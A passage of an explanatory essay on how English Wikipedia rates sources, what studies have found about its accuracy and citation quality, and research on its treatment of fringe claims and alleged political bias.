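A single rating often doesn't suit everything an outlet publishes. Editors treat the *New York Post* as generally unreliable on most subjects but put its entertainment coverage in the middle category. They have deprecated the Russian news site Lenta.ru from 12 March 2014 onwards but have reached no consensus about its earlier articles.

CNET, an American technology site, has three ratings, one for each period of its history:

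- Until October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, CNET counts as generally reliable.
- From October 2020 to October 2022 there is no consensus, because editors saw a decline in standards under the new owner.
- Since November 2022 it counts as generally unreliable, because it began to publish articles that AI had written and that contained many errors.

Under this scheme, a 2015 CNET review keeps its value as a source, and editors don't have to reconsider every old citation. The drawback is that a downgrade can come late. Editors downgraded CNET in February 2023, after the press had exposed its machine-written articles, so for about three months they could cite those articles under a better rating than they deserved.

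CBS News, the American television network's news division, raises the same question about a change of leadership. In October 2025 Bari Weiss, a prominent critic of the mainstream media, took charge there, as Sedensky (2025) reported in *CBS becomes Bari Weiss' 'anti-woke' arena*. An outlet earns its reputation under particular editors and keeps it when they leave, which can happen within a month. But Wikipedia's editors downgraded CNET because its articles got worse, not merely because it had a new owner. By that standard, changing CBS's rating would require evidence of errors, fabrications or missing corrections from after October 2025. Weiss's views would count for little, because Wikipedia's editors try to judge an outlet's accuracy separately from its bias. This standard protects newsrooms from punishment for their politics, but the rating will change only after mistakes have been published,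 and perhaps cited.

### Whether the ratings improved citations

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, studied English Wikipedia's references from 2010 to 2020. They used the edit histories of 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed articles, and measured two aspects of reference quality after each edit.

The first was "reference need". A machine-learning program picked out the sentences that ought to have a citation, such as those containing statistics, and the researchers calculated the share that had none:

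$$\text{reference need} = 1 - \frac{\text{sentences that need a citation and have one}}{\text{sentences that need a citation}}$$

The second was "reference risk", the share of an article's citations that lead to a deprecated or blacklisted source. If 30 of the 40 sentences that need a citation have one, reference need is 25%. If 2 of the article's 50 citations lead to such sources, reference risk is 4%.

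Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, and by the end more than half of the sentences that needed a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. It began to fall in 2016 in the most viewed articles and in 2018, the year the list started, in the random ones.

The researchers also found that the median lifespan of citations to risky sources fell from 146 days in the year before editors rated the source to 45 days in the year after. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 deprecated or blacklisted domains dropped from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% in March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing domains on an outside list of misleading news sites, which the academic Melissa Zimdars compiled, stayed at 0.65%.

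Sourcing was evidently improving for reasons other than the list. On popular pages, the fall in risky sources began two years before the list existed and a year before the Mail decision. Reference need also fell throughout the decade, although a list of bad sources doesn't supply missing citations. The researchers mention campaigns that may have helped, such as one that invites librarians to add references. They also found that newcomers who had edited an article on the same day as an experienced editor were less likely to add risky sources later, so newcomers may learn partly from other editors.

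Another problem is that the researchers measured risk by applying a list from the early 2020s to articles from the whole decade. A website that editors deprecated in 2019 therefore counted as risky in 2012 too. A bad website that appeared in 2020 and had no rating yet did not count as risky, so part of the decline could come from editors turning to poor sources that nobody had listed.

Editors also rate a source after arguing about it, and by then some of them have usually started to remove it, so the argument could cause both the rating and the removals. The comparison with Zimdars's list is the study's closest thing to a control group, and it suggests that editors acted against the sources on their own list in particular. But it can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the campaign that led to it. A stronger test would compare sources that editors narrowly agreed to deprecate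 with sources they came close to deprecating.

The figures on how long citations lasted are the most direct evidence, but they have gaps. The study counts a citation's lifespan only once somebody removes it, so it leaves out citations that are still in place. The main analysis also excludes the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because editors had discussed their status so many times. As a result, the study provides the least evidence about the *Daily Mail* decision, which began the practice.

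I would be reading these results too generously if I considered only removals, because neither measure shows whether a source supports the sentence beside it. An article could score perfectly on both even if the good newspapers it cites never mention its claims.

### What the list leaves out

The list covered 356 web domains in September 2021. By November 2025 it had 880, according to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), which compares Wikipedia with the machine-written encyclopedia Grokipedia. In that paper's data, 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations were to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones, less than 16% in total. The middle and deprecated categories add to this, but most citations lead to sources that editors have never rated.

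Even that probably overstates the list's reach, because Triedman and Mantzarlis compared only articles that appeared in both encyclopedias, and Grokipedia had started with popular subjects. Those articles accounted for about 69% of English Wikipedia's page views in October 2025. The list mostly covers large news outlets, which an article about a small town's bridge may not cite. For the local history that Ana used, editors would have to judge the book itself.

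Editors also do not enforce the ratings strictly. More than a fifth of the articles in the comparison cited at least one generally unreliable source. Some of those citations will be legitimate, such as a link to an organisation's own account of itself.

Few of Wikipedia's 300 or so other language editions keep a list like this, and an English rating does not bind them. In 2022 the East StratCom Task Force, a European Union team that tracks Russian disinformation, found pro-Russian sites in the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions, although the English edition had blacklisted them. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media. Each edition's volunteers make their own decisions, which protects them from English-speaking editors who may know little about the local press. But a small edition then has to repeat, with fewer people, an investigation that a larger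 one has already done.

### Judging a publisher and judging a claim

Editors are supposed to weigh a work and its author as well as its publisher, but a rating on the list mostly concerns the publisher. Will Oremus of *Slate*, who broadly approved of the Mail decision, warned that "Bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum." *The Outline* gave the example of BuzzFeed, which many editors considered unreliable in 2017. Its lists of jokes and celebrity photographs were no use to an encyclopedia, but its investigations team was in contention for a Pulitzer Prize.

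The main argument for rating publishers is that it saves labour. Nobody could discuss 10,000 Mail citations one by one, and readers will not check them either. Baigutanova and colleagues cite a figure that only about 0.3% of page visits lead to a click on a citation. Judgements on single works can also take years to reach the articles that cite those works, as happened with the retracted papers that Shi and colleagues studied. A rating for a whole domain is much easier to apply, because software can recognise the web address.

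The same property spreads mistakes. If Ben misjudges one article, he damages one sentence, but if 80 people misjudge a newspaper, every later editor who cites it gets a warning, even for a sound story that no other outlet covered. The damage may also be hard to see, because an editor who heeds the warning leaves no trace in the article. One new discussion can correct the rating everywhere, as it did for 112 Ukraine, if somebody cares enough to start it.

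A publisher's rating works best as an estimate that editors can override. Ben can use it to judge how much to doubt a story before he reads it. He still has to read the article, because Ana could cite a reliable newspaper for the bridge's opening in 1931 when the article gives 1931 as the year construction began.

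## What accuracy studies found, from Nature's 2005 comparison onward

Baigutanova and colleagues' two measures describe an article's footnotes, so an article could score well on both and still be wrong. Other researchers have looked for errors directly.

### Nature and Britannica

On 15 December 2005 Nature published a comparison of Wikipedia with the online *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its news staff chose 50 subjects from a wide range of sciences, took an entry on each from both websites, and sent each pair to an expert without saying which entry came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and the journalists counted the faults in the 42 usable reviews.

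Nature's reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept. The historian Michael Gordin reviewed the entries on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev and found 19 errors in Wikipedia's and 8 in Britannica's, which accounts for 11 of Wikipedia's 39 extra errors. Without that pair, the totals are 143 and 115, and Wikipedia has 24% more errors instead of 32%.

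Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded that Nature retract its comparison. The company objected that some of the reviewed entries came from its yearbook or its student encyclopedia. One reviewer had faulted the entry on lipids for omissions after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. Another had read passages from two articles that Nature's staff had joined together. Nature had also not checked its reviewers' claims. One of them marked the Italian town "Crotone" as a misspelling of "Crotona", but "Crotone" is the standard form. Britannica also disputed the word "close" in Nature's headline, because Nature had counted a third more errors in Wikipedia.

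Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It replied that it had compared the two encyclopedias' websites, using whatever Britannica's site returned for each subject, and had shortened a few entries from both to make their lengths comparable. Nature admitted that its reviewers might sometimes be wrong, but said their mistakes should not have favoured either side because they did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from. It also said that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points.

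Blind review protects the ranking, but reviewers' mistakes could still affect whether the two encyclopedias count as close. Suppose that 60 of Britannica's 123 errors were reviewers' mistakes, and that reviewers made 60 mistakes about Wikipedia too. Wikipedia would then have 102 errors to Britannica's 63, or 62% more. The difference would still be about one error per entry, which could fairly be called small, but the ratio would look much worse for Wikipedia. If reviewers' mistakes were instead proportional to each total, the ratio would not change. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because Nature never published the full reviews.

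The test covered only science subjects that both encyclopedias treated, so it left out politics, recent history and most of the obscure pages where hoaxes last longest. It also did not account for how fast Wikipedia's editors can correct a page. The reviewers relied on their own knowledge and did not examine citations.

### True, supported and consistent

"Accuracy" can mean that a sentence is true, that its source supports it, or that it is consistent with the rest of Wikipedia. As with the bridge's date, a sentence can be true even if its source does not support it, or false even if its source does. If the town's article gives 1931 and a list of the region's bridges gives 1932, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

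Nature's reviewers judged only whether statements were true. A more recent test also found other kinds of problems. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025), who has edited Wikipedia since 2003, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to find an error in each day's featured article for a month from 5 October 2025. Featured articles have passed Wikipedia's strictest quality review, which only 0.1% of articles do. Bayer checked all 56 alleged errors and agreed with 38, including at least one in 28 of the 31 articles.

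Wikipedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had placed him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. The cited *HuffPost* article supports this, but *People* seems to have named only a winner that year, so the claim is probably false.

The article on the scholar Jozo Tomasevich falsely stated that Croatia's Pelješac peninsula had no roads until 1946, but the source it cited mentions primitive roads, fit only for pack animals, from the early nineteenth century.

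Wikipedia's article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, gave 67 floors in its opening and 70 in the summary box beside it. An apparent vandal had changed the number in 2020, and nobody noticed for five years.

ChatGPT also made mistakes. It said that neither source for the sales of the video game *Terraria* supported the figure of 64 million copies, but one of them, though mainly about a different game, mentioned the figure in passing.

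Bayer was the only judge, and some of the confirmed errors were trivial, such as a wrong conversion of miles into kilometres. The prompt also asked for an error, which may have encouraged the model to find something. The number of articles with at least one error is a poor guide to how many of their statements are false, since a long article contains hundreds of statements. Still, these pages had passed Wikipedia's review and spent a day on its front page, and most of them contained a mistake that an experienced editor thought worth correcting.

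### Medicine and science

English Wikipedia has more than 45,000 medical articles, which people open nearly 1.8 billion times a year, according to *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia*. *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (Smith, 2020) reviewed 89 publications about these articles, 47 of which assessed quality.

The results on accuracy and completeness were "varied at best". One group of researchers judged Wikipedia accurate but incomplete as a reference for surgery. Others compared its drug information with that in Micromedex, a commercial drug database, and found Wikipedia's too uneven for professionals. Most studies that considered medical students found Wikipedia unsuitable for them, while those that considered patients were generally favorable, though these dated from 2008 to 2013.

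The results vary partly because several researchers compared Wikipedia with tools designed for clinicians, which ought to contain more. Others chose unrepresentative samples of articles. Smith thinks an overall verdict on Wikipedia's medical content is impossible, because some articles are far more complete than others and all of them keep changing. The studies agree more closely that the articles stay up to date and are hard to read. Even the easiest required about a ninth-grade reading level.

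Difficulty may matter less to people with some training. In a randomised trial that Smith describes, first- and second-year medical students in Canada used Wikipedia, a digital textbook or UpToDate (a reference service for doctors). The Wikipedia group scored significantly better than the textbook group on a test of short-term knowledge. The result is evidence of Wikipedia's usefulness, not its accuracy, because students can learn a lot from a clear article that contains a few errors.

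Smith's review also wrongly states that nobody had challenged Nature's 2005 finding about Wikipedia. Britannica had demanded a retraction within four months of its publication. Because the review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, a Wikipedia editor could cite it for this false claim, and the source would fully support what the editor wrote.

Retracted papers pose a similar problem because the citation supports the sentence but the journal has withdrawn the evidence. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that such citations make up 0.034% of Wikipedia's citations to scientific papers. Shi warned that this low share is not reassuring, because retractions are rare in science as a whole. According to Retraction Watch, the median delay in repairing these citations was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the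 health sciences and 2,720 days, more than seven years, in the life sciences.

### Finding citations that do not support their sentences

Wikipedia has millions of citations, too many for anyone to check by reading each source. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called SIDE that picks out the citations most worth checking and suggests replacements.

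SIDE starts from the sentence before a citation, together with the surrounding text and the article's title. One component turns these into a keyword search and another into an embedding, and both search a collection of 134 million web pages from August 2019. A neural network then reads the sentence alongside each passage of a page and scores how well the passage supports it. Evidence usually sits in one part of a page, so the page takes the score of its best passage:

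$$\text{score}(c, d) = \max_{p \in d} s(c, p)$$

Here c is the claim, d is the page, and s(c, p) is the score of passage p. SIDE scores the existing citation the same way and suggests another page if that page scores higher.

The researchers had few examples of bad citations to train on, so they trained the network to rank pages that editors had cited above other search results. This assumes that editors usually choose well. To test the network, they mixed citations from featured articles with citations that editors had tagged "failed verification". At a threshold that caught only 15% of the tagged citations, about 90% of the citations the network flagged were tagged. Simply flagging any link to a general address, such as a newspaper's home page, also worked surprisingly well.

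They then asked crowd workers to compare 2,016 of SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations, without revealing which was which. Five workers judged each pair based on one passage from each source. Overall, the workers preferred SIDE's suggestion more than 60% of the time, and about 70% of the time for the 10% of existing citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their claims.

The workers often disagreed with each other, though. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.2 on which source was better and 0.11 on whether Wikipedia's source contained the evidence. The researchers rechecked 136 citations in which the workers had found no evidence. In 41% the cited page did lack evidence, but in 30% it fully supported the claim, sometimes with the evidence spread across several passages.

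The test with Wikipedia users was better because they could read the full sources. Forty-three users made 106 judgements on citations that SIDE had scored poorly. They preferred the existing citation in 16% of cases, SIDE's suggestion in 26%, and neither in about 39%. Because the test covered only low-scoring citations, these figures don't estimate how many of Wikipedia's citations fail.

SIDE looks for a page that agrees with the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If Ana's date is wrong, it will search for a page that repeats the mistake. Some websites copy Wikipedia, as Answers.com did with the false biography of Seigenthaler, and a copy would match the sentence perfectly. An editor would still have to check whether the suggested source is reliable and where it got its information.

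Editors can now check citations with Alaexis's *AI Source Verification*, last updated in March 2026. An editor clicks on a reference, and a language model rates the claim as supported, partly supported or not supported. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues audited biographies and found that about 22% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. The opening should summarise the rest of the article, where most of the citations are, so readers often cannot trace those claims to a source.

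Any such percentage depends heavily on who or what does the judging. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes an audit of answers by AI research agents. For the same answers, a lenient automatic judge found about 3% of citations unsupported, while a strict one found between 14% and 18%. The judges mostly agreed about which citations were sound, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Much of the increase under the strict judge came from rejecting good citations.

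### Contradictions between articles

An article about the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34. Someone reading only one of the articles would have no reason to doubt it.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford to find such conflicts. The researchers first split Wikipedia's text into short statements that each make one claim. For each statement, a language model searches Wikipedia for related passages, reads them, and decides what to search for next. It can also get an explanation of a technical term or help telling apart people who share a name. It then scores, from 0 to 1, how likely it is that something else on Wikipedia contradicts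 the statement, and a person checks the evidence.

To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers took 700 statements at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3%. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is

$$2.576\sqrt{\frac{0.033 \times 0.967}{700}} \approx 1.7\%$$

The range is therefore 1.6% to 5.0%, or 37.6 to 121.9 million statements across the whole encyclopedia. The researchers describe the result as "at least 3.3%", because CLAIRE will have missed some contradictions. That wording is a little too strong, because chance in the sample could have raised the figure. A cautious minimum is 1.6%. These percentages also don't measure the share of false statements, because one wrong date can contradict several correct ones, and two articles that repeat the same mistake don't contradict each other.

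The researchers also collected 331 confirmed contradictions from about 50,000 of Wikipedia's most important articles. More than half involved numbers, and in 23% of all the contradictions the numbers differed by one, often in a date. The cause may be a typing mistake or two sources that count differently, and an editor has to check the sources to find out.

History had the highest figure, 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for mathematics. The paper calls these figures rates, but they are hard to reconcile with an average of 3.3%, and its chart presents them as a distribution across subjects. They may be shares of all the contradictions, in which case history's figure could be highest partly because Wikipedia has so much history content. A sample with 23 confirmed cases is also too small to rank subjects reliably.

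Searching for contradictions is a poor way to detect invented subjects. El Louadi (2025), in *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, describes the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened but had a Wikipedia article from 2007 to 2012. If no other article mentions an invented war, none is likely to contradict it.

CLAIRE also raises false alarms when it confuses people with the same name, mistakes rounding for a conflict, or treats a real disagreement between scholars as an error. On a set of difficult cases labeled by people, it gave a contradicted statement a higher score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

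CLAIRE was more useful when people made the final decision. Eight experienced editors each spent half an hour looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. But the researchers had chosen articles known to contain several contradictions, so editors would probably gain less on ordinary pages, where there are fewer to find and a larger share of the alerts would be false.

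### Why citations matter when few people click them

Editors can act on these alerts, but most people only read Wikipedia. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, measured how often readers of the English edition follow a reference. They logged clicks for four weeks in autumn 2018 and four in spring 2019, and calculated the share of page views with at least one click on a reference:

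$$\text{click rate} = \frac{\text{page views with a reference click}}{\text{all views of pages with linked references}}$$

Wikipedia readers clicked a cited link in 0.29% of page views, or about one in 300. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Computer users hovered over a footnote in 1.4% of views. Of the 24 million web addresses cited, 93% received no clicks in a month.

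Readers seem mostly to have clicked for information that the article lacked, so many of those clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. They clicked a reference in 0.68% of views of short articles and 0.27% of views of long ones, and they clicked more on weaker articles than on stronger ones of the same length. They also favoured references about births, deaths and marriages.

The researchers excluded anyone who edited Wikipedia during those weeks, and editors are the people most likely to check a source. An editor who finds a bad citation can correct the page for every later reader, so a citation doesn't need many checkers. Take an article with 1,000 views a month and 30 references. At the average rate, about three views a month will include a click. If readers spread their clicks evenly, any one reference has about a 10% chance of a visit in a month and almost 70% in a year. A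 writer who invents a source for a popular page therefore runs a real risk that somebody will click on it within a year.

Having to cite a source also affects the writer before anyone reads the article. Ana has to find a page that gives the bridge's date, and in looking for one she may learn that she remembered it wrong. If she misrepresents the page, the evidence stays in the article's history under her account name. One discovery can lead editors to check everything else she has written, as may have happened to Halavais, so she has good reason to be careful if she wants to keep editing under that name.

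None of these studies measured this deterrent effect. It does little to stop someone who opens an account for a single hoax, and it doesn't prevent honest misreading, because editors who misunderstand a source don't know they are citing it wrongly. It also depends on traffic, and about 83% of articles had fewer than 300 views a month.

About a fifth of references had no link. Ana's local history would be one of them if it exists only in print. A reader would have to find a copy to check it, so a writer who wanted to invent a date would be safer attributing it to a book like that than to a website.

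## How English Wikipedia turned against fringe claims, and the charge of political bias

On subjects such as alternative medicine or party politics, people disagree about which sources to trust, and editors must decide whether an article should state a claim as fact or report it as somebody's opinion. English Wikipedia's editors now make that decision very differently than they did in 2001. Critics, including the site's co-founder Larry Sanger, regard the result as political bias.

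### From "advocates say" to "pseudoscience"

Wikipedia's early article on homeopathy, which uses extremely diluted substances as medicine, reported what advocates said and then what critics said. By 2020 it began, "Homeopathy is a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". Early editors frowned on such sentences because they state a contested judgement as fact in Wikipedia's own voice.

Steinsson measured this change in 63 articles on topics that people have linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, including climate, health, race, abortion and international relations. He read the opening section of each article as it stood at the end of every year from 2001, and more often when editors kept rewriting it. Openings are the part that most people read and that editors fight over hardest, so wording that survives there probably has broad agreement. He placed each version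 on a five-step scale:

1. The article treats the fringe view as normal and includes no criticism.
2. It presents an active dispute, in which A says X and B says Y.
3. It stresses the evidence against the fringe view ("some scientists say") but gives supporters room to rebut it.
4. It identifies the view as fringe, for example by citing a scientific consensus, and still mentions the supporters' case.
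5. It states the mainstream position as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe one.

None of the 63 articles moved towards the first step of the scale. Older articles tended to start near that step and climb, while newer ones tended to start high. Steinsson published the wording behind his classifications, so others can check them. But he chose topics that already had a reputation as fringe, so we can learn little from his sample about how editors treated unpopular claims that scientists later accepted.

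The core of the neutrality rule stayed the same, but editors came to interpret it differently. Jimmy Wales had expected something like this, saying in 2006 that neutral point of view is "a term of art and a community fills it with meaning over time."

### Why the losing editors left

Steinsson divided the editors in these disputes into two camps. The anti-fringe camp wanted to rely on strong sources and state their findings as fact. The pro-fringe camp wanted a wider range of sources, partly because its members thought academics and leading newspapers were biased. It also wanted articles to attribute every claim to somebody. On the homeopathy page, pro-fringe editors objected to relying on *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and asked for rebuttals from homeopathy organisations.

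The Arbitration Committee ruled on disputes over climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. It sanctioned editors from both camps for edit-warring, but most of those sanctioned were prolific pro-fringe editors. Experienced editors, many of them from the anti-fringe camp, also helped write new guidelines on reliable sources (2005), fringe theories (2007) and medical sources (2008).

Each victory made the next one easier. Editors who stayed learned the rules and were more likely to become administrators. They also outnumbered their opponents. Suppose Ana keeps adding a homeopathic society's rebuttal to the article, and Ben and three other editors object. Each of the four can remove it once in a day without breaking a rule. To keep up, Ana has to restore it four times, which exceeds the limit of three reverts and puts her at risk of a block. Numbers also matter in discussions. Although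 policy calls for weighing arguments, Steinsson found that a consensus usually needs about two-thirds of the participants.

The ranking of sources gave the anti-fringe camp a third advantage. If *The New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees, editors under the old reading would have attributed a view to each newspaper. Once editors rated the *Times* reliable and the *Post* unreliable, they could call it a conspiracy theory without attribution.

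Some pro-fringe editors kept fighting consensus until administrators banned them, while others adapted or gave up. Those who retired often complained on their talk pages about bias and a "cabal". An editor with about 65,000 edits blamed administrators for treating people unequally according to their politics. The editor also blamed policies that favoured "old media" and the number of editors on contested pages.

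To see whether this happened across the site, Steinsson sampled hotly contested votes on how the neutrality rule applied to fringe topics and checked whether each participant had stayed, left, cut back or been banned. Those who had voted on the pro-fringe side left at a higher rate, and they included many of the most prolific editors. In his view, this explains the timing of the decision against the *Daily Mail*. Editors had argued about source reliability for nearly a decade, but by 2017 many of those who had blocked earlier attempts to prohibit sources had left. Editors deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

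These votes are better evidence than the disputes on individual articles. Steinsson identified some members of each camp from records of disciplinary cases, which helps explain why many of them had been sanctioned. The votes include everyone who took part, whatever happened to them later.

But nobody else can check who went into which camp. A reviewer in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) noted that Steinsson released his classifications of the articles but not of the editors. The reviewer also objected to the definition of the pro-fringe camp, which Steinsson describes as more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". Under that definition, an editor who defended a conservative newspaper could be put in the same camp as one who defended homeopathy. The higher rate of departures therefore does not show whether editors left because they had lost arguments about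 evidence or because they were conservatives among liberals.

### The explanations Steinsson rejects

Donald Trump's election, the Brexit vote and the alarm over "fake news" in 2016 might have made editors stricter. But the articles had already been changing for more than a decade, and the *Daily Mail* was an old newspaper, not one of the new fake-news sites.

Steinsson also doubts that editors changed their minds, because many in both camps voted the same way for years. Nor does he think a new generation of editors took over, because newcomers who edited against established practice had to adapt or leave, and many of the earliest editors already had scientific training.

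Wikipedia may instead have simply followed its sources as they turned against fringe claims. Steinsson accepts that coverage changed on some subjects, such as climate change, but argues that the sources did not all move in the same direction. He adds that editors eventually rated the outlets that kept promoting fringe claims as unreliable. This weakens his case a little, because removing dissenting sources would make the remaining ones look more united whether or not journalists and scientists had changed their views. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of changes in the sources from the effect of editors' decisions about which sources to use.

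Wikipedia's core rules did not guarantee the outcome, since the Croatian edition had the same ones and its articles lent credence to pseudohistory. Steinsson's mechanism works for any organised group that wins early and outlasts its opponents, whether or not it has the better evidence.

Departures can also make articles more moderate. Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2021), in *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, followed contributors to Wikipedia's articles on US politics. Changes in who took part accounted for 80% to 90% of the shift toward more moderate content, and changes in contributors' own views for the rest. Strongly slanted contributors wrote less over time. Departures from both extremes leave a more moderate group, but departures from only one shift the group's average toward the other side.

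### Measuring slant in words

Greenstein and Zhu had earlier looked for political slant in Wikipedia by counting phrases that Democrats in Congress used more than Republicans, such as "estate tax", and phrases that Republicans preferred, such as "death tax" for the same thing. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), they used this method to compare Wikipedia and Britannica articles on the same subjects in US politics. They compared 3,918 pairs of articles, according to beSpacific's *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, which summarises an earlier version of the research.

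Their slant score is negative if an article leans Democratic and positive if it leans Republican, and they define bias as its size regardless of direction:

$$\text{bias} = |\text{slant}|$$

If one article scores −0.3 and another +0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3. An encyclopedia can therefore look balanced overall even if every article in it is slanted.

Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased. The gap in bias was smaller for articles that editors had revised more often. It almost disappeared when the researchers measured bias per word, because Wikipedia's articles are longer and so contain more of the phrases used to measure bias.

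The method's weakness is that a party's favourite phrase may also be the ordinary name for something. "Estate tax" is the term in US law, and an encyclopedia would use it whatever its editors' politics. The method also counts articles that contain none of the phrases as neutral, although they might be slanted in other ways. Greenstein told Kellogg Insight, in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, that follow-up studies suggest those articles usually are neutral.

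The same article reports that Wikipedia's 70,000 or so articles on US politics had drifted towards neutrality on average, mostly because newer articles balanced the older ones and only slightly because editors revised existing ones. The Signpost's reviewer saw some tension between this drift and Steinsson's finding, because Steinsson treats the winning camp as liberal. Both findings can be true, since Greenstein and Zhu counted phrases across many political articles, while Steinsson judged how 63 article openings treated fringe views. An article can become blunter about a conspiracy theory without adopting either party's vocabulary.

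### The leaning of cited newspapers

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, looked at which news outlets editors cite. They started with 29.3 million citations from May 2020 and found a political score for the outlets behind 4.9 million of them. The scores come from the Facebook followers of each outlet, whom Facebook sorts into five groups from very liberal to very conservative. If p is the share of followers in each group, an outlet's score is

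$$-2p_{\text{very liberal}} - p_{\text{liberal}} + p_{\text{conservative}} + 2p_{\text{very conservative}}$$

The average citation scored −0.51 on this scale, which runs from −2 to 2 with moderates at zero. An outlet would get that score if 25% of its followers were very liberal, 30% liberal, 22% moderate, 17% conservative and 6% very conservative. The lean was similar across subjects, though citations in sports articles were somewhat more conservative and those in articles about India more liberal.

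Yang and Colavizza tested whether this lean came from editors choosing accurate outlets. They used reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, and found no clear pattern. Compared with outlets rated "mostly factual", those rated "high" leaned slightly more liberal, those rated "very high" leaned less liberal, and those rated "mixed" leaned the most liberal. *The Guardian*, which the website rated "mixed", received more than half of the citations to very liberal outlets. Topic and reliability together explained only about 5% of the variation in political scores.

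The main weakness is that a score describes an outlet's followers rather than its reporting, and it applies equally to every article from that outlet, even when editors cite a liberal newspaper for a football result. There is also no baseline. If the news stories available to editors also had an average score of about −0.5, choosing among them at random would have produced the same result.

### The tone of the articles

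Rozado (2024) measured the tone of Wikipedia's references to political terms in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He took 1,628 terms from existing lists, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations, and collected up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each one from a 2022 copy of Wikipedia. He used the language model GPT-3.5 to rate each paragraph's use of the term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), then averaged the scores.

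Right-leaning people and organisations had lower scores than left-leaning ones in most groups, including US presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists. Rozado called the difference "mild to moderate". He found none for American think tanks and a negligible one for British members of parliament. The model also associated right-leaning names more often with anger and disgust, and left-leaning names more often with joy.

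Rozado checked his method on 24 words with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity" and "Joseph Goebbels", and got the expected results. But Bayer (2024), in a review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, pointed out that Rozado had apparently not compared the model's judgements with those of human experts. One paragraph in Rozado's data describes a union that clashed with Republicans and with the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. The model marked it as negative for the institute, although it only reports a conflict.

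Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, so Bayer suggested that Rozado might be judging an international encyclopedia by a national standard. Among Western leaders, the former Australian prime minister Tony Abbott had the lowest score, while Scott Morrison, a later prime minister from the same centre-right party, shared the highest.

Rozado also assumed that a neutral encyclopedia would describe both sides equally favourably. Wikipedia's rule instead requires articles to reflect what reliable sources publish. If those sources report more scandals about one party, an article that follows them will score as less favourable to that party. Bayer compares this with Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a major mathematics prize. The list is 97% male because 97% of the winners are men.

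Conservatives can answer that editors decide which sources count as reliable. If those ratings are biased, an article can follow its sources perfectly and still be slanted. None of these measurements can rule that out, because they cover what editors wrote or cited, not how accurate the excluded outlets were.

Rozado found that the same associations appear, to a mild or moderate degree, in the numerical representations OpenAI's models use for words. Wikipedia is a likely cause, since developers train language models on it. But he could not rule out a common cause, such as news coverage that influenced both.

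A newer paper compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 to counter Wikipedia's perceived bias. According to a review by Bayer and Mitchsavl, the paper concludes that both encyclopedias are generally left-leaning. If so, either Grokipedia has inherited Wikipedia's slant or the zero point on the paper's scale is not where most people would put the political centre.

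### Sanger's proposals and his ban

Sanger drafted the original neutrality rule, which he meant to cover a broad spectrum of views and describe controversies without settling them. He has condemned the way editors now interpret it. In *Nine Theses*, a reform programme on the Encyclosphere wiki, he first demands that Wikipedia stop deciding by consensus, which he calls "an institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent. He also wants it to abolish source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject.

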